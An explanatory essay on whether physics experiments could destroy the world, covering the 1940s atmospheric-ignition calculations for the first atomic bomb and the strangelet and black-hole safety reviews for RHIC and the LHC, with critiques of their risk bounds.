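# Experiments on fundamental physics as an existential risk, and the arguments for accepting it

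## Experiments that could destroy a world: the basic ideas

Some experiments in fundamental physics create conditions that may never have existed anywhere before. Since the 1940s, a small number of physicists and philosophers have asked whether such an experiment could start a process that destroys the Earth or even the observable universe. The question mostly concerns particle colliders, which drive beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light.

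Official reviews have found present colliders safe. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, concluded that well-established physical laws firmly exclude the feared mechanisms at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), found no danger in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. These reviews do not settle how strong such an assurance can be when the possible loss is total, or whether it would still hold for someone with far more power than any laboratory has today.

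### A risk to the experimenter and a risk to the world

Marie Curie died of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, after years of exposure to the radioactive substances she had learned to isolate. In *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that she could not have known of the danger, and that only a fear of everything new would have saved her. He also thinks such fear would have left everyone else worse off. Physics continued after her death, and radiation therapy has since saved many cancer patients.

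Then he changes the laws of physics. Suppose that purifying radium had set off a runaway reaction and ignited the atmosphere. Curie would have done the same work, with the same care and the same ignorance, and everyone would have died of it. (Yudkowsky goes on to ask whether an intelligent species should ban novel experiments altogether, which is a much harder question.)

In this subject, the experimenter is whoever decides to create the new conditions. This could be a laboratory, a state, a future civilisation or an AI system. Curie was the experimenter in her own case. At RHIC, the experimenter was Brookhaven and arguably also the United States government, which authorised the start.

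Creating new conditions is different from measuring what already exists. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a physicist who purifies radium adds something new to the world, while one who weighs a rock does not. Energy creates new conditions when it is concentrated in a small volume, not simply when there is a lot of it. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if total energy were the right measure, a batter hitting a fastball would be running a far more dangerous experiment than any accelerator. Two protons colliding at the LHC release about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but in a space far smaller than an atom.

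In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. The examples in this grid are his.

| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| A group or country | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

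Curie's death belongs in the top right cell, and the death of everyone in the imaginary version belongs at the bottom of the same column. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Unlike the Chernobyl accident, a reaction that consumed the whole atmosphere would be an existential catastrophe. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost. It matters little here, because most of the physical scenarios would leave nobody alive. One of them is too broad in scope for the grid, since it would also destroy any life it reached beyond Earth.

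### Why trial and error fails

People have learned to manage most dangers by living through them. Bostrom lists poisonous foods, earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and wars. These have caused disasters many times, and the survivors adjusted. People can learn this way only if someone survives to notice the mistake and has a chance to avoid repeating it, as Curie's colleagues and successors did. A mistake that kills everyone leaves, Bostrom writes, "no opportunity to learn from errors". He concludes that people must foresee such dangers and pay for precautions before anything has gone wrong. He also doubts that existing institutions and instincts are adequate for this, because they developed in response to dangers that humanity survived.

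People can recover from most losses, and one great discovery may make up for a run of failed experiments, but nothing can make up for the destruction of the world. Suppose that each experiment has an independent probability *p* of destroying the world. The chance of surviving *k* experiments is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 99.9% for a single experiment and about 37% for a thousand. The safety record would stay clean until a disaster happened, so experimenters who judged the risk by that record would grow more confident right up to that point.

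The reviews cannot rely on trial and error, so they use two substitutes. The first is theory, which physicists use to work out what known laws allow. The second is the record of natural collisions. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, many of them with more energy than a collider can supply. Ellis and colleagues calculate that these collisions amount to about a hundred thousand complete LHC research programmes on Earth alone, "and the planet still exists". Inferring from this record that a collider is safe is called the cosmic-ray argument. It depends on how similar the natural and artificial collisions are, and Ellis and colleagues concede that new heavy particles made in a collider would tend to move slowly, while those made by cosmic rays would pass through the Earth at high speed. They then extend the argument to denser bodies, such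 as neutron stars, that would stop fast particles too.

Theory also has a weakness as a guide to safety. Physicists run experiments, as Bostrom notes, because they do not fully know what will happen. Gertler argues in *Existential risks from fundamental physics research*, a short reference entry, that the risk is extremely small if current models are true, but more worrying if they might be mistaken in the conditions being tested. Jaffe and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to assume the laws of physics will not break down in bizarre ways in conditions only slightly different from familiar ones. They add that anyone who allows for arbitrarily bad physics cannot put a limit on the risk. Their argument is persuasive for RHIC, because earlier machines had already studied more energetic collisions between the constituents of matter, but it would be less persuasive for an experiment that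 went far beyond the conditions already explored.

### Four ways it might happen

Physicists have examined four scenarios in most detail.

- **Atmospheric ignition:** a nuclear explosion heats the air so much that its atomic nuclei begin to fuse, and the energy they release carries the reaction through the whole atmosphere.
- **Strangelets:** a collision produces a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of up, down and strange quarks, which converts the ordinary matter it touches until it has consumed the Earth.
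- **Black holes:** a collision produces a microscopic black hole that fails to evaporate, settles inside the Earth and swallows it.
- **Vacuum decay:** empty space turns out to be a false vacuum, stable against small disturbances but not in its state of lowest energy, and a violent enough disturbance starts a change to a lower state that spreads outward at nearly the speed of light.

Vacuum decay is the one scenario in which the destruction would spread beyond the Earth. It would create an expanding bubble in which matter as we know it could not exist. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* contrasts this with an exploding star, which would at least leave rocks, gas and dust from which new planets could form.

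### Probabilities, bounds and expected deaths

Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make from what they currently know. A coin hidden under someone's hand has already landed, but a person who can't see it still gives heads a probability of one-half. His own example is the first atomic bomb test. Physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom counts it as the first man-made existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. The people who had to decide in 1945 could act only on what was known then, and the same is true of anyone deciding about a collider now.

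Reading a risk bound as an estimate often causes confusion. An estimate is a judgement of how likely the catastrophe is. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly treated three in a million as the limit of acceptable risk and said that the calculated figure was slightly lower. That calculated figure was an estimate, though a badly supported one. A risk bound is a figure that the true probability should not exceed, though the true probability may be far lower, or zero.

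Natural collisions can put an upper bound on an experiment's risk. Suppose that *N* comparable collisions have occurred in nature without disaster. If the chance of disaster in each were much larger than 1/*N*, one would very probably have happened already. An experiment with *n* collisions therefore carries a total risk of no more than roughly *n*/*N*. This bound does not hold if the natural collisions are not comparable, or if survivors would see a record without disasters whatever the risk. For vacuum decay at RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues compared about 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions with some 10⁴⁷ natural ones, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

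Other bounds are much looser. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars to bound the risk from strangelets at RHIC at 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten planned years. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that such a figure leaves the actual risk unknown, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He proposes that anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the true probability equalled the bound.

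To answer that, one needs the size of the loss as well as its probability. Expected deaths are the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Kent takes the bound of 2 in 100 million and a world population of six billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

On this measure, a chance that most people would ignore in their own lives is comparable to the certain death of 120 people. The weakest of the strangelet bounds that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the survival of the Moon, about one in 100,000, gives 60,000 deaths. Both numbers are upper limits because they come from bounds, and neither is a forecast that RHIC would kill anyone. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the theoretical arguments rather than these bounds. The calculation counts only people alive at the time. Counting people who would otherwise have lived later can increase the total enormously,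 but whether to count them is a separate dispute.

### The debate since 1942

Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, raised the possibility of igniting the air or the oceans as early as 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). Physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, investigated it before the first test. Three scientists from the project concluded in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely to start, because the heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied.

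Colliders entered the debate in 1983, when the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a future accelerator might trigger vacuum decay. They found no reason to worry, because cosmic rays had already collided with each other many times at far higher energies. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that their analysis did not directly cover heavy ions, the large atomic nuclei that RHIC would later use. He considered heavy ions in a 1983 talk at Brookhaven and reached the same conclusion, though he thought better data on the makeup of the highest-energy cosmic rays would sharpen the limits.

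In 1999, as Brookhaven was preparing to start RHIC, public concern led the laboratory's director, John Marburger, to commission the review by Jaffe and colleagues. They considered black holes, vacuum decay and, most closely, strangelets, and saw no reason to delay. In the revised version of their paper, they declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent focused on that question in his 2003 paper and complained that hardly anyone had seriously examined it.

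CERN received its first official safety report on the LHC in the same year. As the machine neared completion in 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop it from starting, as Physics World reported. CERN's management had by then asked Ellis and colleagues to update the 2003 analysis, and they confirmed its conclusion. Four of the five authors worked at CERN. The laboratory also submitted the work to its Scientific Policy Committee, a body of 20 external scientists. Five members examined it in detail, and the full committee unanimously endorsed their findings. In a statement just before the first beam, CERN (2008) quoted its director general, Robert Aymar, calling any suggestion of a risk "pure fiction".

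By 2025 some attention had shifted from existing machines to what a far more advanced civilisation might be able to do. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They identified 105 suitable researchers and received 20 responses. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% probability that our vacuum is a false one and, if it is, an 18.8% probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay, though 11 of the 20 put the second probability at zero. The sample is too small to represent physicists in general, and Stone and colleagues do not claim that it does. Some researchers declined to take part because they feared that the press would turn the results into a story about present-day experiments. Stone and colleagues insist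 that the findings have no bearing on the safety of those experiments.

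## The first case: whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller and a few other physicists were discussing a bigger bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would set off fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller worried that the same heat might ignite the air. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, describes the episode. By Bethe's account, Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the laboratory, got "quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe stayed behind and did the calculation.

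### How the reaction would spread or die out

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion joins light nuclei. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei are light enough to release energy when they fuse. They never fuse at ordinary temperatures because they are positively charged and repel each other. In very hot air they move faster, and some collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion.

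1. The bomb heats the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei begin to fuse.
2. Each fusion throws out fast particles, which collide with nearby nuclei and heat them.
3. Those nuclei fuse in turn, and the hot region grows.
4. Meanwhile the hot region loses energy. Its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and the radiation escapes, because air is transparent.

The reaction spreads through the whole atmosphere if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses to radiation. Otherwise, the air cools and the reaction stops.

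Several scientists wrote to Bethe to ask why stars can burn steadily if air and water cannot. Bethe (1946) answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Radiation escapes from the sun very slowly, so the interior stays hot. A bomb heats only a small volume, and radiation carries the energy away very quickly.

### The calculation in report LA-602

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the Los Alamos report LA-602 of August 1946. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy stayed where the reaction produced it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, at any energy.

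They then compared the two sides of the account at each temperature, using a ratio they called the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy produced by fusion

A factor above 1 means the reaction dies out. Konopinski and his colleagues found that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature but shrank as the air got hotter. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan published with the interview, thinks the three physicists found this a little too low for comfort.

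The safety margin of 1.6 applies only to air far hotter than an atomic bomb could make it. Bethe put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about one million degrees, roughly 100,000 times lower than the temperature at which that margin applies. Even there, the margin looks thin because energy production rises in proportion to how readily nitrogen fuses, so a true value 60% higher than the assumed one would have eliminated it. However, the assumed value was meant to be an overestimate.

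The heated region would also have to be large. The fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller fireball would lose its energy before it could sustain the reaction. To heat a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV, a fission bomb would have to burn roughly a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium and put all of the energy into the air. Konopinski and his colleagues expected at most 1% of the energy to be available for this, which raises the requirement to about a hundred million kilograms, compared with about six kilograms in the bomb used in the first test, codenamed Trinity.

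A larger fireball would also lose energy through the inverse Compton effect, named after the same Arthur Compton. Light escaping a large volume of hot air collides with electrons and takes energy from them, so the losses increase as the fire grows. The three physicists calculated that these losses would stop the burning within a few hundred metres.

They treated the spreading reaction as a simple advancing front and left open what Kent quotes as the "distant probability" that it might burn in some more complicated way. They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive fallout.

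The report came out thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on it when deciding to go ahead with the test. The people who made that decision had earlier calculations by Bethe and Konopinski, which Bethe said had already settled the question. Teller was slightly less categorical. In October 1945 he told Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

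### Later checks

Bethe's 1946 article made the case against ignition to the public without using secret data. The common elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, where the temperature reaches about 20 million degrees. If they could react explosively at that temperature, they would already have done so there. He calculated that even at that temperature, the most probable reactions would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the energy lost to radiation. He acknowledged that ideas about the temperature inside stars rested partly on theory, and he treated the comparison with stars only as supporting evidence. He also wanted a new, detailed study before anyone tested an improved bomb.

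Teller asked for a new analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. According to Wellerstein, the physicist Gregory Breit and his group reworked the problem from first principles, improved on some of the methods in LA-602, and reached essentially the same conclusion. Checking again was sensible because weapons designers could be badly wrong about their own devices. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb.

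The most thorough of these checks came after Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin* in November 1975. The US government asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to investigate. Its director replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), using measurements of nitrogen fusion that Konopinski's group had lacked. These agreed well with the standard theory of how fusion falls off at lower energies. Batzel knew of no way to reach even a tenth of the temperature required. He added that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, more than 99% of the energy would end up as radiation, and the air would settle at a temperature far too low to keep the reaction going.

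His staff also simulated explosions under conditions far more favourable to ignition than the real ones. They modelled a 375-megaton bomb in air whose nitrogen was much more reactive than the measurements allowed. Fusion in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton bomb and more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, and fusion in the water added 0.006%. Batzel concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was "completely impossible" in either the air or the sea.

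Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had an obvious interest in that answer, although the fusion measurements had appeared in an open physics journal. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) also points out that a report calling something impossible has shown only that it is impossible if the argument is sound. Here the conclusion rests on several arguments, and for it to be wrong, the energy balance, the behaviour of stars, the measured reaction rates and the simulations would all have to mislead in the same direction.

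### Three in a million

The limit of three in a million that Compton reportedly set does not come from any of these calculations. It comes from *The American Weekly*, where in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him. She wrote, in a passage that Inside Science reproduces, that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" and the project continued. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller and does not match Buck's text.)

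Her account makes one claim about physics and another about what Compton would accept, and the claim about physics has little support. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which one could derive it. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about this, and the physicist Kurt Gottfried relayed the answer. Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe also rejected attaching any probability to ignition, because no plausible event could produce the necessary conditions. He had already written in his published reply to Dudley that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

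Bethe was less emphatic soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Better evidence justified some of the change, but Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had also grown tired of the subject and was playing down how much concern there had been in 1945. Still, the earlier phrase was a physicist's way of describing a strong argument against ignition, and it doesn't support a figure of three in a million.

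The claim about acceptance is harder to dismiss, because Compton could have held to a threshold even if the calculated figure was worthless, and Kent argues that he probably did. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article. It made him look like a man who had gambled with the future of humanity, so he had good reason to correct it if she had misunderstood him. Kent infers that Compton did regard a three-in-a-million risk of global catastrophe as roughly the limit of what was acceptable in the wartime effort to build the bomb. Kent also notes that the magazine's readers do not seem to have been troubled by it.

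Silence is fairly weak evidence, and another remark in the same article suggests the opposite. Compton told Buck that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out accepting any risk. Perhaps he meant it as a response to a danger nobody had yet calculated, and thought of three in a million as practically zero. The calculated risk was also suspiciously close to the threshold, just below it. There may have been only one number, a loose way of saying "very small", which Compton or Buck turned into both a limit and a result when retelling the story. Kent's inference would then be too precise, though Compton would still have believed there was some risk and let the work continue.

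### The wartime case for accepting it

Someone who believed the three-in-a-million figure could still have defended going ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war had been killing more people than that on an average day. If the bomb shortened the war by even a week, or kept Hitler from being the only leader to have one, the risk could look worth taking.

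The argument is much weaker for the test itself than for the start of the project, because much of it depended on circumstances that had changed. In 1942 the Allies had reason to fear a German bomb. By the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, Germany had been out of the war for two months, and the remaining benefit was an earlier end to the war with Japan. Any danger also extended to people in neutral countries. None of this makes the test reckless in hindsight, since the true risk was zero or nearly so.

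### Who knew and who was asked

Even inside the project, some people knew much less about the question than others. Bethe said that he never thought about it at Trinity and worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail. Fermi took joking bets on whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere. James Conant, one of the war's most senior science administrators, had heard the jokes, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Compton reportedly set the threshold for acceptable risk, but according to Bethe, he never saw the calculations that would have shown whether the project met it and was still uneasy in 1959.

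Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in his book *The Doomsday Machine* that the scientists were more worried than they later admitted. He also reports finding no evidence that they raised the matter with civilian leaders in Washington. Wellerstein does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he agrees that in 1945 the idea of igniting the atmosphere was harder to dismiss as nonsense than Bethe later suggested.

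In Germany the question did reach Hitler, if the memoirs of his armaments minister, Albert Speer, are accurate. Speer wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling over a glowing star. Inside Science attributes Germany's decision to give up the bomb largely to logistics, so it would be wrong to conclude that Hitler gave it up to protect the world.

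The clearest contemporary objection came from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little about nuclei. In March 1946, as the US Navy prepared to explode a bomb underwater, he wrote to Bethe that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared what would happen to science if the public later discovered that physicists had relied on flimsy arguments. Officials forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project, and the Navy exploded its bomb underwater that July.

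## Strange matter and black holes in particle colliders

By 1975 physicists had measured how readily nitrogen fuses and could use the data to assess the risk of atmospheric ignition. But nobody has observed a strangelet or a microscopic black hole, so anyone assessing these dangers has to reason about objects that may not exist. They can use theory or the cosmic-ray argument, and the two groups of physicists who examined RHIC in 1999 disagreed about which to trust more.

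### What a strangelet would have to do

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. The strange quark is heavier, and particles that contain one normally decay within about a nanosecond. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same quantum state, so when many up and down quarks crowd together, some have to take high-energy states. If a few of them turn into strange quarks, they can drop into empty low-energy states. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that this drop in energy might outweigh the strange quark's extra mass. A lump of strange matter would then have less energy than an ordinary nucleus with the same number of quarks.

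Ordinary nuclei would not turn into strange matter by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at the same moment. Contact with a large enough strangelet would remove that obstacle by letting the quarks change one at a time. Kent lists five conditions that must all hold before a collision at RHIC could destroy the Earth this way:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets can be stable with a negative electric charge.
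3. Collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to reach other matter.
4. Such a strangelet survives the impacts that slow it down.
5. It then fuses with nuclei and forms larger negative strangelets, in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

The charge matters because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet, which would gather electrons and behave like an odd, heavy atom. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that a strangelet with a charge of positive six would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ per second. Kent pointed out one exception in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). The pressure inside the Sun would overcome the repulsion, so the reaction could in principle start there if a contaminated detector part were reused on a spacecraft that ended up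 in the Sun. He considered this risk small but worth handling carefully.

A nucleus would attract a negatively charged strangelet, which would absorb some of the nucleus's protons and neutrons and become positive. The strangelet would then capture electrons until its charge turned negative again, and the cycle would repeat. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimate that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth when it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram. Above about 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom, and the sign of its charge would no longer matter. It might eventually consume the whole planet and leave a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

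Growth could stop earlier, for example if the strangelet reached a stable positive form or the energy it released broke it apart. Nobody could reliably calculate either outcome, and Jaffe and colleagues knew of "no absolute barrier" to rapid growth, so their case for safety depends on a dangerous strangelet never forming.

### The theoretical case against it

Jaffe and colleagues called the stability of strange matter "unlikely, but not impossible". In their models, the forces between quarks mostly reduce its stability, and it is stable only if one of the theory's main quantities is unusually low. Astronomers have found no sign of strange matter in stars. On Earth, a light strangelet would look like a very heavy atom of a common element, such as nitrogen with seven times its usual mass, and searches for such atoms have found nothing.

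A negative charge is even less likely. An up quark has a charge of +⅔, while down and strange quarks each have −⅓, so equal numbers of all three would have no net charge. Because strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain fewer of them and therefore be positively charged. Stronger forces between the quarks would favour strange quarks and could make the charge negative, but would also tend to push the matter apart.

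Small lumps of strange matter would be less stable than large ones, because a larger share of their quarks lies at the surface. A collider could only make small ones. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that a strangelet lighter than about 10 to 30 protons could be stable at all.

They found that producing a strangelet was the hardest condition to satisfy. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, but heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot, and they repeat a comparison of producing one this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. The collision would also have to supply enough strange quarks. A strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of +4 needs 12, while one with the same mass and a charge of −1 needs 22.

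Jaffe and colleagues estimated the probability of producing a strangelet with a model that physicists had fitted to the production of light nuclei. Each added proton or neutron multiplies the probability by about 0.02, and each added strange quark by about 0.2. For the strangelet with a charge of −1, the probability is one in 10⁴⁶ per collision. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance of producing even one is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. In the model, strangelets are also rarer at higher energies, which would make RHIC safer than the older machines at Brookhaven and CERN that had already fired heavy nuclei at fixed targets.

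That figure applies only if strangelets form roughly the way ordinary nuclei do. Jaffe and colleagues thought the safety margin was large enough to allow for errors in the model, and that several separate arguments would have to fail together. Dar and colleagues also found it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet, but they did not think theory could settle the question and wanted a limit based on observation. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments convincing. He adds that if strange matter were stable and RHIC could make it with a negative charge, the remaining steps to catastrophe would be plausible.

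### Fast collisions and slow ones

The Moon offers good evidence because it has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic-ray nuclei strike the iron in its soil directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there in five billion years, at or above the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator. If any had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a small lump of strange matter.

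The weak point in this comparison is that the collision products move at different speeds. On the Moon, a moving nucleus hits a stationary one, and the products fly onward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so a heavy product can be left almost at rest. Strangelets should be about as fragile as nuclei, and Dar and colleagues estimated that one moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit something. Strangelets could therefore have formed on the Moon many times and broken up each time, while one made at RHIC could be slow enough to survive.

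The chance that a strangelet comes to rest intact in lunar soil falls steeply as its speed increases, according to a formula from Jaffe and colleagues. For a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1, the chance is about 17% at a tenth of the speed of light, less than one in a thousand at a fifth, and about 3 in 10²⁴ at half.

The strength of the evidence from the Moon's survival then depends on how many strangelets would emerge slowly. In known collisions, particles emerge over a wide range of speeds. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that strangelets would too, so a few of those made on the Moon would be slow enough to survive. After considering several versions of this assumption, they treated a lunar strangelet as a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. They then calculated a bound for each kind of collision that might be a fair comparison, by dividing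 RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by the effective number on the Moon.

| Collisions on the Moon | Effective number | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful bound |

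The bounds in the first two rows differ by a factor of 500,000, although both are based on cosmic rays hitting the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues favoured the tightest bound because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was nearly as good as gold for making them. But RHIC collides gold with gold, and the Moon has too little gold for a comparison. Kent objected that if only collisions between very heavy nuclei made dangerous strangelets, none of these bounds would hold, even if Jaffe and colleagues were right about the speeds.

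### The evidence from exploding stars

Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the center of mass of the two nuclei. The Moon's survival would then not be evidence of safety, so they looked for natural collisions that would leave a strangelet moving slowly. In interstellar space, two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide almost head-on, much as the beams do at RHIC. A slow strangelet from such a collision would stay in the surrounding gas. If the gas later collapsed to form a star, the strangelet would be inside it and would convert it into strange matter, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova.

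Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that each star of the Sun's mass would then contain about 10¹⁶*p* strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years, and they argued that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had made supernovae half as common again. That puts *p* below about 10⁻¹⁹, and over RHIC's ten years:

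10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million

They also considered a strangelet that consumed its star too slowly to cause an explosion. A galaxy full of such stars would still be too bright, because the energy must eventually be released. In their most pessimistic version, a star takes 100 times as long to convert as the Earth does, and the bound rises to 2 in a million. This bound covers a slow destruction of the Earth before the Sun engulfs it.

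The supernova bound does not rule out dangerous strangelets that decay before they can end up in a star. Interstellar gas takes millions of years to become a star, and a strangelet that decayed within that time would do no harm in space, but one made at RHIC would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to reach solid matter and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues considered such a lifetime contrived but possible. Kent was more concerned about the assumption that strangelets survive impacts at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The calculated number of surviving strangelets varies with the cube of that limit, so halving it makes the bound eight times weaker.

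Neither the lunar nor the stellar evidence would rule out a strangelet that formed only at rest and decayed within a few years. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that, under worst-case assumptions, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" for RHIC. They also pointed out that inventing a strangelet that the evidence can't rule out doesn't make RHIC more likely to produce one. They are right, but someone who takes the worst case seriously then has only the theoretical arguments left, and Dar and colleagues had hoped to avoid relying on those.

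### How little the Moon's survival rules out

The lunar bounds are easy to misread, even if every physical assumption behind them is correct. In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent explains that each bound corresponds to the risk at which the Moon should have received, on average, one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. At that level of risk, the Moon could still have received none. If the collisions are independent and the expected number of dangerous strangelets is *m*, the chance of this is e⁻ᵐ, or about 37% for *m* = 1.

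The table applies this to the weakest of the lunar bounds, one in 100,000.

| Suppose the risk at RHIC were | Expected strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a risk of one in a thousand but very weak evidence against a risk of one in 100,000, because at that lower risk the Moon would still have survived more than a third of the time. For the usual 95% confidence, the bound would have to be raised to about 3 in 100,000.

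Kent says his argument does not depend on the factor of three, which is minor when the choice between iron and gold can change the answer by a factor of thousands. The correction matters more for what it suggests about the original review. He guesses that the reviewers had noticed that a near-certain disaster at RHIC would imply at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and a survival chance of about e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This apparently huge safety margin depends on assuming that disaster at RHIC is nearly certain. If the risk is instead one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the survival chance rises to 37%.

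### The reassurances that were withdrawn

The first version of the Brookhaven review gave bounds ten times weaker than the revised ones. Two of the original bounds were 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, and Kent quotes the review as saying these still left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 10,000 means up to 600,000 expected deaths. The review also described the supernova result as 10⁸ times below what RHIC's safety required. Multiplying 2 in 100 million by 10⁸ gives 2, so a bound that weak would have been consistent with the near-certain destruction of the Earth within a few years.

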